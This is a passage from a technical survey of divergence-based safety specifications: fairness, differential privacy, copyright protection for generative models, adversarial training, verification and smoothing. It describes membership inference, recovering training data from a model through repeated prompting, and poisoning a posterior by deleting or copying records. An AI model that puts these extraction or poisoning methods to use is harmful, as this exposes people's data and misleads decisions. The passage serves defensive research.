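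The drawback of the ratio version is that the college must leave much to chance. If it admits one applicant with certainty, it must admit everyone with certainty, however large the finite distances between them, because otherwise a refusal would have probability zero for the first applicant and a positive probability for someone else. With d = 3, which allows a ratio of about 20, the most it can separate two applicants symmetrically is to admit one with probability 0.953 and the other with probability 0.047. Total variation with d = 1 would let it admit one and refuse the other with certainty. This is a serious objection for admissions or parole, since few institutions would defend refusing one excellent candidate in twenty by lottery.

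Both versions are convenient to compute. Under the ratio condition, M(x) gives each outcome at most e^(d(x,y)) times the probability that M(y) gives it. Since d is known in advance, this inequality is linear in the probabilities, so an ordinary linear program can find the fair classifier with the lowest expected loss. For 1,000 people and two outcomes, the program has about two million such inequalities. The resulting classifier covers only the people in the program, and Dwork and colleagues note that extending it to a wider population is a further problem.

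Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to the metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) likewise calls a careful choice of metric crucial. If the metric treats a biased test score as a real difference between applicants, a classifier can satisfy the condition and still reproduce the bias.

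### Hiding whether a record was in the training data

Differential privacy is a special case of this fairness condition, as Dwork and colleagues point out. Databases take the place of people, and the distance between two databases is ε for each record in which they differ. A randomised training algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

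Pr[ M(d) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε Pr[ M(d′) ∈ S ]

ε-differential privacy caps the max-divergence between a mechanism's output distributions on two datasets that differ by one record at ε. The cap applies in both orders because either dataset can be the one with the extra record.

The requirement guards against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in the training data. This is one of the ten properties that MLS² covers. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the model's probabilities with and without the record. Mironov notes that differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε for every possible result, whatever else the attacker knows. An attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 67 per cent sure if ε is ln 2, but 99.3 per cent sure if ε is 5, so a large ε guarantees little protection against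 such an attacker.

Limiting total variation does not give comparable protection. Suppose a training algorithm works normally except that, with probability 0.001, it stores Anna's record word for word in the model. If her record is not in the data, the same text appears in the model by accident with probability one in a billion. The total variation between the two cases is only about 0.001, but an attacker who finds the text can multiply the odds that Anna was in the data by a million, and so be practically certain that she was. If the algorithm treats a million people this way, it exposes about 1,000 of them.

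The KL divergence is also small. With Anna's record present in the first distribution, it is 0.013 nats, compared with a max-divergence of 13.8. *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (2019) calls the version of differential privacy that limits KL divergence "KL differential privacy". Mironov shows that such a limit constrains the expected change in the logarithm of the attacker's odds, while standard differential privacy constrains the change for every result. A KL limit can therefore keep Anna's expected loss tiny without protecting her in the one case in a thousand when the model contains her record.

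A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. With ε = 0, it is a total variation limit of δ. Mironov distinguishes two ways it can fail. The protection may weaken gradually, so that Anna can still plausibly deny being in the data, or it may collapse completely with probability δ, and ε and δ alone are not enough to tell which. The standard advice is to set δ far below 1/N for N contributors. For a million people, that means far below one in a million, which rules out the algorithm above.

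Developers accept these relaxations largely because they want to add Gaussian noise during training. If one record can shift a quantity by r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two output distributions is αr²/(2σ²). With r = σ, this is 0.5 nats at order 1 and 5 nats at order 10. The divergence grows without limit as α increases because the ratio between the two Gaussian densities is unbounded in the tails. Gaussian noise therefore cannot meet the pure definition for any finite ε.

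Rényi differential privacy limits the divergence at one chosen order above 1, and the limits for successive releases add up at that order. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) places such definitions between pure and (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Zero-concentrated differential privacy is stricter because it limits the divergence at all orders, a requirement that *Rao Differential Privacy* (2025) calls quite strong. For training with Gaussian noise, a finite but fairly high order seems the sensible compromise.

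### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies the same kind of limit to copying. For each copyrighted work C, it assumes a "safe" model trained without access to C. A generative model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, the divergence of p's output distribution from the safe model's is at most k. Since k is measured in bits, increasing it by 1 doubles the allowed ratio between the two models' probabilities.

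Total variation is poorly suited to preventing a model from reciting protected text, because two models might differ by only 0.01 even when one of them recites such a text 1 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent loss of quality may be tolerable, but reciting the text that often very likely is not.

With max-divergence, the guarantee is direct:

p(copy) ≤ 2^k · safe(copy)

The KL version needs an additional assumption. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities stays within a fraction a of its average, except with probability δ. Then

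p(copy) ≤ 2^((1+a)k) · safe(copy) + δ

These two bounds differ enormously for long passages. Suppose the safe model gives a 200-token passage a probability of e^(−600), or 3 nats per token, and the limit is 20 nats in total. Under max-divergence, the passage's probability is at most e^(−580). A KL limit alone allows a probability of about 0.034, by the formula of Gerchinovitz and colleagues for large limits. If a model recites the passage with that probability, its log-ratio is almost never near its average, and the error term δ is at least 0.034 for any reasonable a. The KL version therefore guarantees little until someone has shown that δ is tiny.

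To build a model that meets the definition, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. The max-divergence version takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescales the results to sum to 1. The KL version does the same with the square root of the probabilities' product. If each model reproduces its own protected text half the time and the two are otherwise identical, both versions remove the protected text entirely and give a k of 1 bit, even though the total variation between the two models is 0.5.

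In a test with language models of 350 million parameters, the average k per token was 7 per cent of the next token's entropy for max-divergence and 1.7 per cent for KL, and prediction improved slightly in both cases. Another test applied a filter to an image generator, discarding any sample whose probability was too far above the probability the safe models gave it. The filter rejected 3.5 per cent of samples, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either of two planted pictures. The formal limit was about 501 bits, which allows a probability ratio of about 2^501. Vyas and colleagues argue that this limit may still be meaningful, because they estimate that a safe model's probability of producing a particular image exactly is about 2^(−7680). Their argument covers only exact copies, and a recognisable copy with a few altered pixels needs a separate calculation.

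More recent work has kept the definition but tends to use KL divergence. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a large "risky" model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method moves as far towards the risky model's distribution as a KL budget allows, and it carries unused budget forward. It also reduces the early budget when the prompt looks like text the risky model has memorised.

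He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the risky model. The best setting that closed at least 75 per cent of the copying gap between the two models scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. On a separate set of biographies, evidence supported 53 per cent of its factual claims, compared with 9 per cent for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower. These measurements are better evidence than the formal limit, because the total budgets for 200 tokens ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. At 20 nats, the KL limit allows the 3.4 per cent recitation rate in the example above, and at 4,000 nats neither divergence would rule out constant recitation.

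### Objections to near access-freeness

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still give users verbatim copies. One of his constructions uses a training algorithm that stores each work with a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect, and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. After the data split, only one of the two models has the work stored. For the matching prompt, that model outputs the work with probability 1 and anything else with probability 0. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is therefore 0 for every output except the work, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the work with probability 1.

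This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their k depends on the prompt and is very large for this one. A specification that fixes k for all prompts excludes the model. Cohen's other construction shows that a fixed k fails too, because users can repeat a prompt. If the safe model is a fair coin and k = 0.1, a model may answer prompt j with the j-th bit of the training data 53.6 per cent of the time. After about 5,400 repetitions, the majority answer is wrong less than once in a million, so a user who repeats each prompt that often can recover the whole dataset bit by bit.

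Neither construction resembles a normal language model, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. He also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi in which repeated prompting raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent with an ordinary caption, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent with optimised prompts. The experiment suggests that the objection about repeated prompts applies in practice. Cohen considers it good evidence of a weakness, but notes that the implementation fixed the share of samples to accept instead of fixing k.

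Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, also raise a legal objection, arguing that copying a work is still infringement even if the defendant could have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this is no defence, since the model did have access to the work. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), argue that stability requirements of this kind are too broad, because they restrict material whose copyright has expired, and too narrow, because they miss protected expression that reaches the model through another work. Cohen replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula, and that a condition sufficient to prevent copying is still worth having.

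Vyas, Kakade and Barak do not appear to have published a reply to Cohen's proofs. Their original paper discusses a prompt that contains the protected text. A safe model would also repeat that text, and they consider this acceptable, just as people don't blame a word processor for pasting text. That defence doesn't cover Cohen's case, in which the user supplies only ideas.

Cohen's alternative starts from users who would be very unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. He proves that differentially private training also protects these users when they use the real model, provided that no protected expression appears in more than one training item. If such a user's risk of copying without access is β and the training data give access to N protected works, the real risk is at most about e^ε N β. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a risk of one in ten needs a β of about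 three in a billion. (Cohen's text says about one in a million, which seems to omit the factor e^ε.) He conjectures that conscientious users can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even a user who accepts this much risk could barely meet the requirement. He also concedes that nobody can check β, and that preparing data this way for a whole foundation model is hopeless.

### The cost of a cap and the difficulty of checking it

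A ratio cap also limits how far the model can depart from its reference on harmless matters. If the safe model gives the correct birthplace of a minor poet a probability of one in a million, a cap of 10 bits lets the better model give it at most about one in a thousand. A KL limit can allow a larger increase on one such fact if the divergence is small enough elsewhere. This may be why He and colleagues found worse factual accuracy, although better fluency, when they replaced KL with max-divergence. Vyas and colleagues themselves warn that max-divergence may be too strict for some applications and exclude models that are arguably safe.

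Differential privacy is stricter still, because it implies near access-freeness with the same limit and also covers any quantity of generated text. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) conclude that using it for this purpose has significant drawbacks. They add that known near access-freeness guarantees range from about 10 to 1,000, and that it is unclear whether differential privacy would perform any worse with such loose limits.

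Checking a cap from outside is difficult because the largest ratio may belong to an output that nobody has seen. For single tokens, a program can compare every probability. But the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, and Chen and colleagues warn against ignoring the improbable ones, because both divergences are sensitive to them. They estimate KL by sampling answers from the model and averaging the log-ratios. If a model recites a text once in a million answers, a sample of 10,000 will miss it 99 per cent of the time. Missing it hardly affects the estimated average but can make the estimated maximum completely wrong. Even in ten million samples, an event whose probability had doubled from one in a million would occur only about 20 times, compared with about 10 without the change.

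Testing differential privacy by sampling would require a complete training run for each sample, so developers rely on a proof about the algorithm and the noise it adds. The fairness condition is easier to check, because an auditor with access to the classifier's probabilities can compare them directly for any pair of people. Chen and colleagues point out another weakness of near access-freeness, which is that a defendant can choose the safe model, and a defendant with more resources can build a better safe model and report a smaller k.

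The operator of a generative model is in a better position than an outside auditor because it can compute an answer's probability under both models before releasing it and reject the answer if the ratio is too high, as Vyas and colleagues did with images. If the operator accepts a share ν of answers, the max-divergence is at most the chosen threshold plus log₂(1/ν) bits. Accepting half the answers adds only 1 bit to this bound but doubles the average number of attempts per released answer.

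## Training and verifying a classifier against a limit

A car's classifier has to respond to every image, unlike a generative model, whose operator can compute an answer's probability and reject the answer. The trained classifier itself therefore has to satisfy the limit. Developers can add the distance to the training loss, which makes violations rarer, and then try to prove that none remain.

### How each distance moves the logits

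Training changes a network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient, which is the set of the loss's derivatives, fixes the direction and size of each step. For a fixed reference P and a prediction Q = softmax(z), the KL divergence expands to

D(P‖softmax(z)) = Σ_y P(y) ln P(y) − Σ_y P(y) z_y + ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The first sum does not contain z. The derivative of the second part with respect to the logit z_j is −P(j), and the derivative of the last part is exp(z_j)/Σ_k exp(z_k), which is the softmax probability of label j. Together they give

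∂D/∂z_j = Q(j) − P(j)

So each logit moves in proportion to the error in its label's probability. The exponential in softmax makes this relationship simple. *Meta Soft Label Generation for Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the derivative with respect to the predicted probability as −P(j)/Q(j), which is huge when Q(j) is tiny. But a tiny softmax probability barely changes when its own logit changes, and the two effects cancel.

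For the squared 2-norm distance, nothing cancels the weak response of softmax:

∂/∂z_j Σ_y (Q(y) − P(y))² = 2 Q(j) [ Q(j) − P(j) − Σ_k Q(k)(Q(k) − P(k)) ]

The factor Q(j) in front makes the gradient shrink toward zero when the network assigns almost no probability to a label that should have a lot. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, so P assigns "pedestrian" probability 1. The table shows the gradient for the pedestrian logit, where a negative value means training raises the logit.

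| Prediction (clear road, cyclist, pedestrian) | KL divergence | Squared 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | −0.99 | −0.036 |
| (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) | −0.9999 | −0.0004 |

In the last row, the network assigns a high probability to a class other than the label, and the squared 2-norm hardly corrects it. This weak correction can be an advantage if the label is a mistake, because KL divergence pushes the network hardest towards the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability.

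The order of the arguments matters for training too. With the prediction first, the gradient is Q(j)[ln(Q(j)/P(j)) − D(Q‖P)], which again has Q(j) as a factor. In the earlier example of the cyclist whose probability falls from 0.09 to 0.0001, the gradient for the cyclist logit is −0.09 with the reference first and −0.0007 with the disturbed prediction first. A developer who wants training to restore vanished warnings should therefore put the reference first.

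Another way to avoid the fading is to compare logits instead of probabilities. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher", and they found that squared error between the logits worked better than KL divergence. They also show that the two losses become similar when the logits are divided by a large number, called the temperature, before softmax, because KL divergence then mainly matches logits too.

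### TRADES

TRADES is the best-known method for training with a distance between clean and disturbed predictions. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They start from the robust error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong either as they are or under some permitted disturbance. This is the sum of the natural error, from inputs it already gets wrong, and the boundary error, from inputs it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for such a disturbance to push them across.

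The two parts can conflict. In one of the paper's toy examples, the correct label alternates in stripes along a line, and each stripe is as wide as the largest disturbance. The best ordinary classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50 per cent each.

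Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace both parts with smooth upper bounds. For several labels, the loss for an image x with label y becomes

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max_x′ L(f(x), f(x′))

where f is the network's prediction, L is a loss such as cross-entropy, and x′ ranges over all permitted disturbed versions of x. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises the largest change in the prediction. The developer sets the balance with 1/λ. Each training step then runs as follows.

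1. Add a very small amount of random noise to every image in the batch. The second term is at its minimum when x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero and the search could not start.
2. Compute the gradient of the second term with respect to the image, change every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the term, and bring any pixel that has moved too far back to the permitted range. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues repeat this 10 times, with steps of 0.007 and a limit of 0.031 per pixel.
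3. Update the weights to lower the sum of both terms.

Many descriptions of TRADES give KL divergence as the second term, although Zhang and colleagues name cross-entropy. The cross-entropy between two predictions is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first prediction. Under glare, that entropy accounts for 0.358 of the 0.402 nats of cross-entropy. It does not depend on x′, so the search in step 2 finds the same disturbance with either term. Step 3 differs because the entropy depends on the weights, so a developer who uses cross-entropy also pushes the network towards more confident predictions on clean images, which a limit on the distance does not require.

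The order of the two predictions also varies. Zhang and colleagues say the two may be swapped, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the term as a KL divergence with the disturbed prediction first. Anyone comparing results for "TRADES" should check which version each experiment used.

Changing 1/λ had a large effect on CIFAR-10. These are the results for an 18-layer network. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classified correctly under a 20-step attack.

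| 1/λ | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9 per cent clean accuracy and 56.6 per cent robust accuracy. The leading earlier method, which trains directly on attacked images with their correct labels, had reached 87.3 and 47.0 per cent. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. These figures are now of historical interest, and they depend on the attack. The same network kept 81 per cent accuracy under one attack and 56.4 per cent under another with 1,000 steps. Only the lowest figure is informative about the worst case, and even that is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Zhang and colleagues list five earlier CIFAR-10 defences whose robust accuracy fell to between 0 and 15 per cent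 when other researchers attacked them properly.

### Is the loss of accuracy necessary?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness need not reduce accuracy. They show that images from different classes lie well apart in real datasets, unlike the stripes in the toy example, so a function that changes slowly enough around each image could be both accurate and robust. They attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that either do not make the network's output change slowly enough around each image or generalise poorly to new images.

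*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) instead traces the conflict to the usual definition of robust error, which favours a prediction that stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of an image. The paper's alternative requires the prediction for x′ to match the true label probabilities for x′. The paper's objection applies to any specification that limits the distance between the predictions for x and x + r. If heavy glare makes it less certain that a road is clear, such a specification penalises a classifier for becoming less certain. The alternative is hard to apply because nobody knows the true label probabilities of a disturbed image, whereas a program can always compute the prediction for the clean one. For disturbances too small to hide anything from a person, the older definition seems good enough.

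### Later versions of the KL loss

Robust training still uses KL divergence in 2026, often combined with distillation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a standard loss that penalizes the KL divergence between a student's prediction for an attacked image and the prediction of a teacher, which is a separate, fixed network. In TRADES, by contrast, both predictions come from the network being trained, so it can reduce the divergence by making its predictions on clean images less confident.

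Other work takes the KL loss apart. Let t be the correct label, and let P̂ and Q̂ be the distributions over the remaining labels, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

D(P‖Q) = kl(P(t), Q(t)) + (1 − P(t)) D(P̂‖Q̂)

where kl is the two-outcome divergence from the discussion of Pinsker's inequality. For the undisturbed and glare predictions, the first part is 0.037 nats. Among the remaining labels, the split between cyclist and pedestrian changes from 90:10 to 75:25, a divergence of 0.072 nats, but this is multiplied by 0.10 and so contributes only 0.007.

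*Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that this factor suppresses what a student could learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to the wrong labels. The factor shrinks as the teacher becomes more confident. Decoupled distillation therefore gives each part its own weight. *REDistill* (2026) does the same, and *CAKD* (2024) extends the split to other groups of labels. These papers aim to make students more accurate, but separate weights also suit safety requirements that depend on low-probability labels, such as a requirement that a car brake when the probability of a pedestrian passes 5 per cent. If both weights are 1, the decoupled loss is never smaller than the KL divergence, so keeping the loss below 0.05 also keeps the KL divergence below 0.05, but smaller weights do not guarantee this.

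All these losses are averages over training images, so a network can have a low loss and still not be robust on one class. Huang warns in his slides that a network may be robust for inanimate objects but vulnerable for "human", and describes a training method that concentrates on the class with the lowest robustness.

### Experiments that swap the divergence

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the more direct comparisons of divergences in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on question answering, sentiment analysis and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The loss included a divergence between the model's predictions for a text before and after a small disturbance to the numbers that represent its words. They tried KL divergence, squared Hellinger distance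 and Jensen–Shannon divergence, each with random disturbances and with a search for the worst disturbance.

The table shows the average gain in percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. "Shifted" tests use texts on other topics or in another style, and "adversarial" tests use fixed sets of texts that other researchers wrote to mislead such models.

| Disturbance and divergence | Ordinary tests | Shifted | Adversarial |
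|---|---|---|---|
| Random, KL | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Random, Hellinger | +0.9 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| Random, Jensen–Shannon | +1.1 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Worst case, KL | +1.4 | +1.0 | +6.8 |
| Worst case, Hellinger | +1.6 | +1.7 | +5.1 |
| Worst case, Jensen–Shannon | +1.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |

KL divergence had the largest gain on the adversarial tests with the worst-case search and the smallest with random disturbances. Its lead over Hellinger also comes mostly from one test. KL and Hellinger scored within 0.5 points of each other on two sets of questions with distracting sentences, but on HANS, an entailment test, KL scored 67.7 per cent and Hellinger 63.2. When Cheng and colleagues removed half the training labels, the lead on HANS shrank to 2.5 points and every method scored close to chance.

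Cheng and colleagues suggest that an asymmetric divergence may be better at keeping a model from learning superficial cues, but a simpler possibility is that the divergences penalize changes with different strengths. Jamoussi and Kountouris point out in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) that, for small changes, an f-divergence is roughly the KL divergence multiplied by φ″(1), the second derivative at 1 of the function φ that defines the divergence. Total variation is an exception because its function has a kink at 1. For Jensen–Shannon divergence, this constant is ¼, so if a developer replaces KL with Jensen–Shannon and keeps the same weight on the term, the main effect is to make the penalty on small changes a quarter as strong.

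Cheng and colleagues tuned the weight for each method, choosing from 1, 4 and 10. But for disturbances as small as theirs, a weight of 10 on Jensen–Shannon divergence corresponds to only 2.5 on KL, so no Jensen–Shannon penalty they tried was as strong as a KL penalty with a weight of 4 or 10. Part of KL's apparent advantage on the adversarial tests may therefore have come from a stronger penalty.

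Jamoussi and Kountouris tested the role of strength with a family of skewed Jensen–Shannon divergences. These replace the average of P and Q with the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, and the constant φ″(1) becomes α(1 − α). The constant is largest at α = 0.5, nearly three times its value at α = 0.1 or 0.9. They fine-tuned an image classifier on four datasets with nine random starts each, hiding 2 per cent of the input as the disturbance. Accuracy and log loss were best at or near α = 0.5 on all four datasets.

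This fits the idea that strength matters, but it does not isolate strength, because α also changes the shape of the divergence. A cleaner test would adjust the weight to keep the penalty for small changes the same for every α. The experiment also measured performance on ordinary test images, not under attack. Jamoussi and Kountouris say that this kind of analysis cannot show which divergence to prefer, since any real difference must come from larger changes or from properties such as symmetry and boundedness.

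Developers should retune the weight whenever they change the divergence. Until more experiments retune it for each divergence over comparable ranges, none of these results is a strong reason to train with KL rather than a similar divergence.

### Softmax in a linear verifier

Training lowers the divergence for the disturbances that the search finds. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a limit holds for every permitted disturbance. Many verifiers use linear inequalities, which suit networks of ReLU neurons because each neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. In the encoding on Huang's slides, each neuron has a variable t that is either 0 or 1. The output must equal the input when t = 0 and must be zero when t = 1. A solver can then search all combinations of t values across the neurons.

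With this encoding, the requirement that the top label stay the same is easy to state exactly, because it only compares logits and needs no softmax. A limit on one label's probability is nearly as convenient:

Q(y) = 1 / ( 1 + Σ_(k≠y) exp(z_k − z_y) )

If the verifier has an upper bound on every difference z_k − z_y, it can substitute them all into the formula for Q(y) to get the lowest possible Q(y). An ∞-norm limit sets two requirements for each label, a lower and an upper bound on its probability. If the verifier has shown that no disturbance moves any of the road-scene logits, 4.5, 2.2 and 0, by more than 0.1, then each difference moves by at most 0.2.

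| Label | Undisturbed | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.916 |
| Cyclist | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.108 |
| Pedestrian | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

No probability changes by more than 0.020, so an ∞-norm limit of 0.05 holds.

KL divergence needs more care because it adds up contributions from all labels. Inserting the lowest probability for each label into Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) gives 0.038 nats, twenty times the true maximum of 0.0019 nats over all logits in the range. The result is too high because the three lowest probabilities sum to less than 1 and so cannot occur together. A verifier can avoid most of this error by using the adjusted terms from the discussion of KL divergence, P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) − P(y) + Q(y). Each term is largest at one end of its label's interval, and the three maxima add up to 0.0020 nats.

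Intervals also discard information about how the logits move together. Suppose the only disturbance is a change in brightness, which raises the cyclist's logit relative to that of clear road by up to 0.2 and lowers the pedestrian's by the same amount. The probability of clear road never falls below 0.8837, but the intervals allow it to fall to 0.8803 because they include cases where both logits rise together.

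Linear bounds on softmax can preserve this connection. An exponential curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points over the interval between them, so the verifier can replace each exp(z_k − z_y) with such a line to get an upper bound on the sum that is linear in the logits. The function 1/(1 + s) lies above its tangents, so applying a tangent to the bound on the sum gives a linear lower bound on Q(y). In the brightness example this lower bound is 0.8835, very close to the true minimum. These bounds work best when the logits can vary only a little, because a straight line fits a short stretch of an exponential much better than a long one.

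### The safe radius

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang), which also introduced the uncertainty requirement, instead treats the network as a black box. Each requirement is a function s(x) of the network's outputs that is negative when there is a risk. For example, s could be the lead of the top label minus a required lead of 0.31. For the undisturbed road scene, s is 0.90 − 0.09 − 0.31 = 0.5.

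Let Q(s) be the greatest rate at which s can change between x and any other input x̂ within a distance d:

Q(s) = max |s(x) − s(x̂)| / ‖x − x̂‖

A disturbance of size r can then lower s by at most r times Q(s), so s stays at or above zero as long as r is no larger than

safe radius = s(x) / Q(s)

Dividing a value of 0.5 by a greatest rate of 2 gives a safe radius of 0.25. If the quotient exceeds d, the proof covers only disturbances up to d, because the rate hasn't been checked beyond that distance. The radius may be smaller than necessary, because the fastest change may be one that raises s, which does no harm.

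A limit on a distance fits this form if s is the threshold minus the distance between the predictions for x and x̂. The choice of distance then affects how conservative the radius is. Total variation grows roughly in proportion to a small disturbance, so its greatest rate hardly depends on d. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance, so its greatest rate rises with d. Suppose a disturbance of size r produces a divergence of r² and the threshold is 0.04 nats, so the true safe radius is 0.2. With d = 0.2, the greatest rate is 0.2 and the method gives the true radius. With d = 0.4, the greatest rate is 0.4 and the method gives only 0.1. Anyone using KL divergence here should try several values of d.

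The paper's tool, DeepQuant, searches for the greatest rate without using derivatives. It evaluates points on a grid around the best input so far and moves whenever it finds a better one. Otherwise, it halves the grid spacing and tries again. A graphics processor can evaluate many points at once, which made the search 25 times faster in a test with 1,000 images.

On small networks, DeepQuant's results were close to those of exact tools. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, it nearly matched DeepGO's reference values with about 2,000 queries to the network, compared with DeepGO's 13,000. On another network with five inputs, DeepQuant took 130 seconds and DeepGO took 2,680. DeepGO was faster on two of the smallest networks. Larger image classifiers had no reference values, so Xu, Ruan and Huang compared DeepQuant with random sampling. On ten images of handwritten digits, DeepQuant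 found higher rates of change than random sampling did with a million disturbed images, and it used far fewer queries. They also ran it on five large ImageNet classifiers, but only for disturbances within one 50 × 50 square of one image.

Xu, Ruan and Huang say that their method can verify robustness. Their theorem is correct, but it requires the true greatest rate, and their search guarantees only a local maximum, which may be lower. If the search finds 2 and the true rate is 5, the tool reports a safe radius of 0.25 when the theorem supports only 0.1. Any such error makes the reported radius too large, so the radius is an estimate, not a proof. A search is conclusive only when it finds a violation. Exact tools spend much of their time ruling out what a search may have missed, which makes the speed comparison less impressive.

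A proof needs an upper bound on how fast s can change, and Huang's slides show how DeepGO uses one. If s can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and equals 0.5 and 0.4 at two points 0.1 apart, it cannot fall below 0.35 anywhere between them. DeepGO adds points until the lowest value the bound allows is close to the lowest value found. The number of points grows steeply with the number of inputs. In the speed test, going from two inputs to five increased DeepGO's time from 15 seconds to 2,680. Even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

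### Certificates from divergences between noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing, the noise-based method that Li, Wang and colleagues used to certify the top label, also works for large networks. The smoothed classifier's probability for each label is how often the network chooses that label for noisy copies of the image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between the distributions of noisy copies of x and x + r is ‖r‖²/(2σ²), where ‖r‖ is the 2-norm of the disturbance r.

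Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) developed certificates of this kind for f-divergences in general. They consider every distribution of inputs within a given divergence of the noisy copies of x and compute the classifier's worst result over this set, which includes the noisy copies of x + r. The proof uses the divergence to compare noisy inputs, not predictions, so this divergence is not the distance in the specification.

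Suppose the network chooses "clear road" for 90 per cent of the noisy copies of x, and the disturbance has size σ/2. The divergence between the two input distributions is 0.125 nats, so by the two-outcome inequality, the network also chooses "clear road" for at least 72 per cent of the noisy copies of the disturbed image. The exact minimum for Gaussian noise is 78 per cent. The KL bound is lower because it also covers distributions that no shift of the image could produce. In practice, the 90 per cent is an estimate. If it comes from 1,000 noisy copies, a cautious developer would use about 87 per cent, and the certificate then holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

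General divergences are useful when the noise is not Gaussian or when the size of the disturbance is measured differently. Huang says his group used f-divergences to certify the reward of a smoothed reinforcement-learning agent against disturbances measured in a range of p-norms.

Smoothing also gives provable limits on the distance between predictions, because the KL divergence between the label distributions with and without a disturbance r is at most ‖r‖²/(2σ²). A smoothed classifier therefore meets a KL limit of 0.05 nats for every disturbance up to 0.316σ, and a total variation limit of 0.05 for every disturbance up to 0.125σ, without any analysis of the network.

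The noise needed to guarantee a low KL divergence in this way can make images unrecognisable to any classifier. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a disturbance can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 0.031, which gives a 2-norm of up to about 1.7. To guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.05 nats for all such disturbances, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5.4, on pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

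## Distances between posterior distributions over weights

The methods above protect predictions against changes to the input. An attacker who can reach the training data has no need to touch the input, because a few altered records can change what the model learns. A specification can guard against this by limiting how far the posterior over weights moves. For every dataset d′ that differs from the clean data d in at most k records, it might require

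D( P(W | d′) ‖ P(W | d) ) ≤ c

This requirement specifies no input, so nobody has to predict which images the attacker will use later. It also suits models whose weights people read directly. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, reanalysed a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. One weight in their model is the average effect of the loans on profit. Deleting or copying 20 records changed its posterior mean from −4.71 to 6.28, which would probably reverse a policymaker's decision.

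### KL divergence between two Gaussians

For two Gaussian distributions over one weight, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the KL divergence is

D(N₁‖N₂) = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + ( σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)² ) / (2σ₂²) − ½

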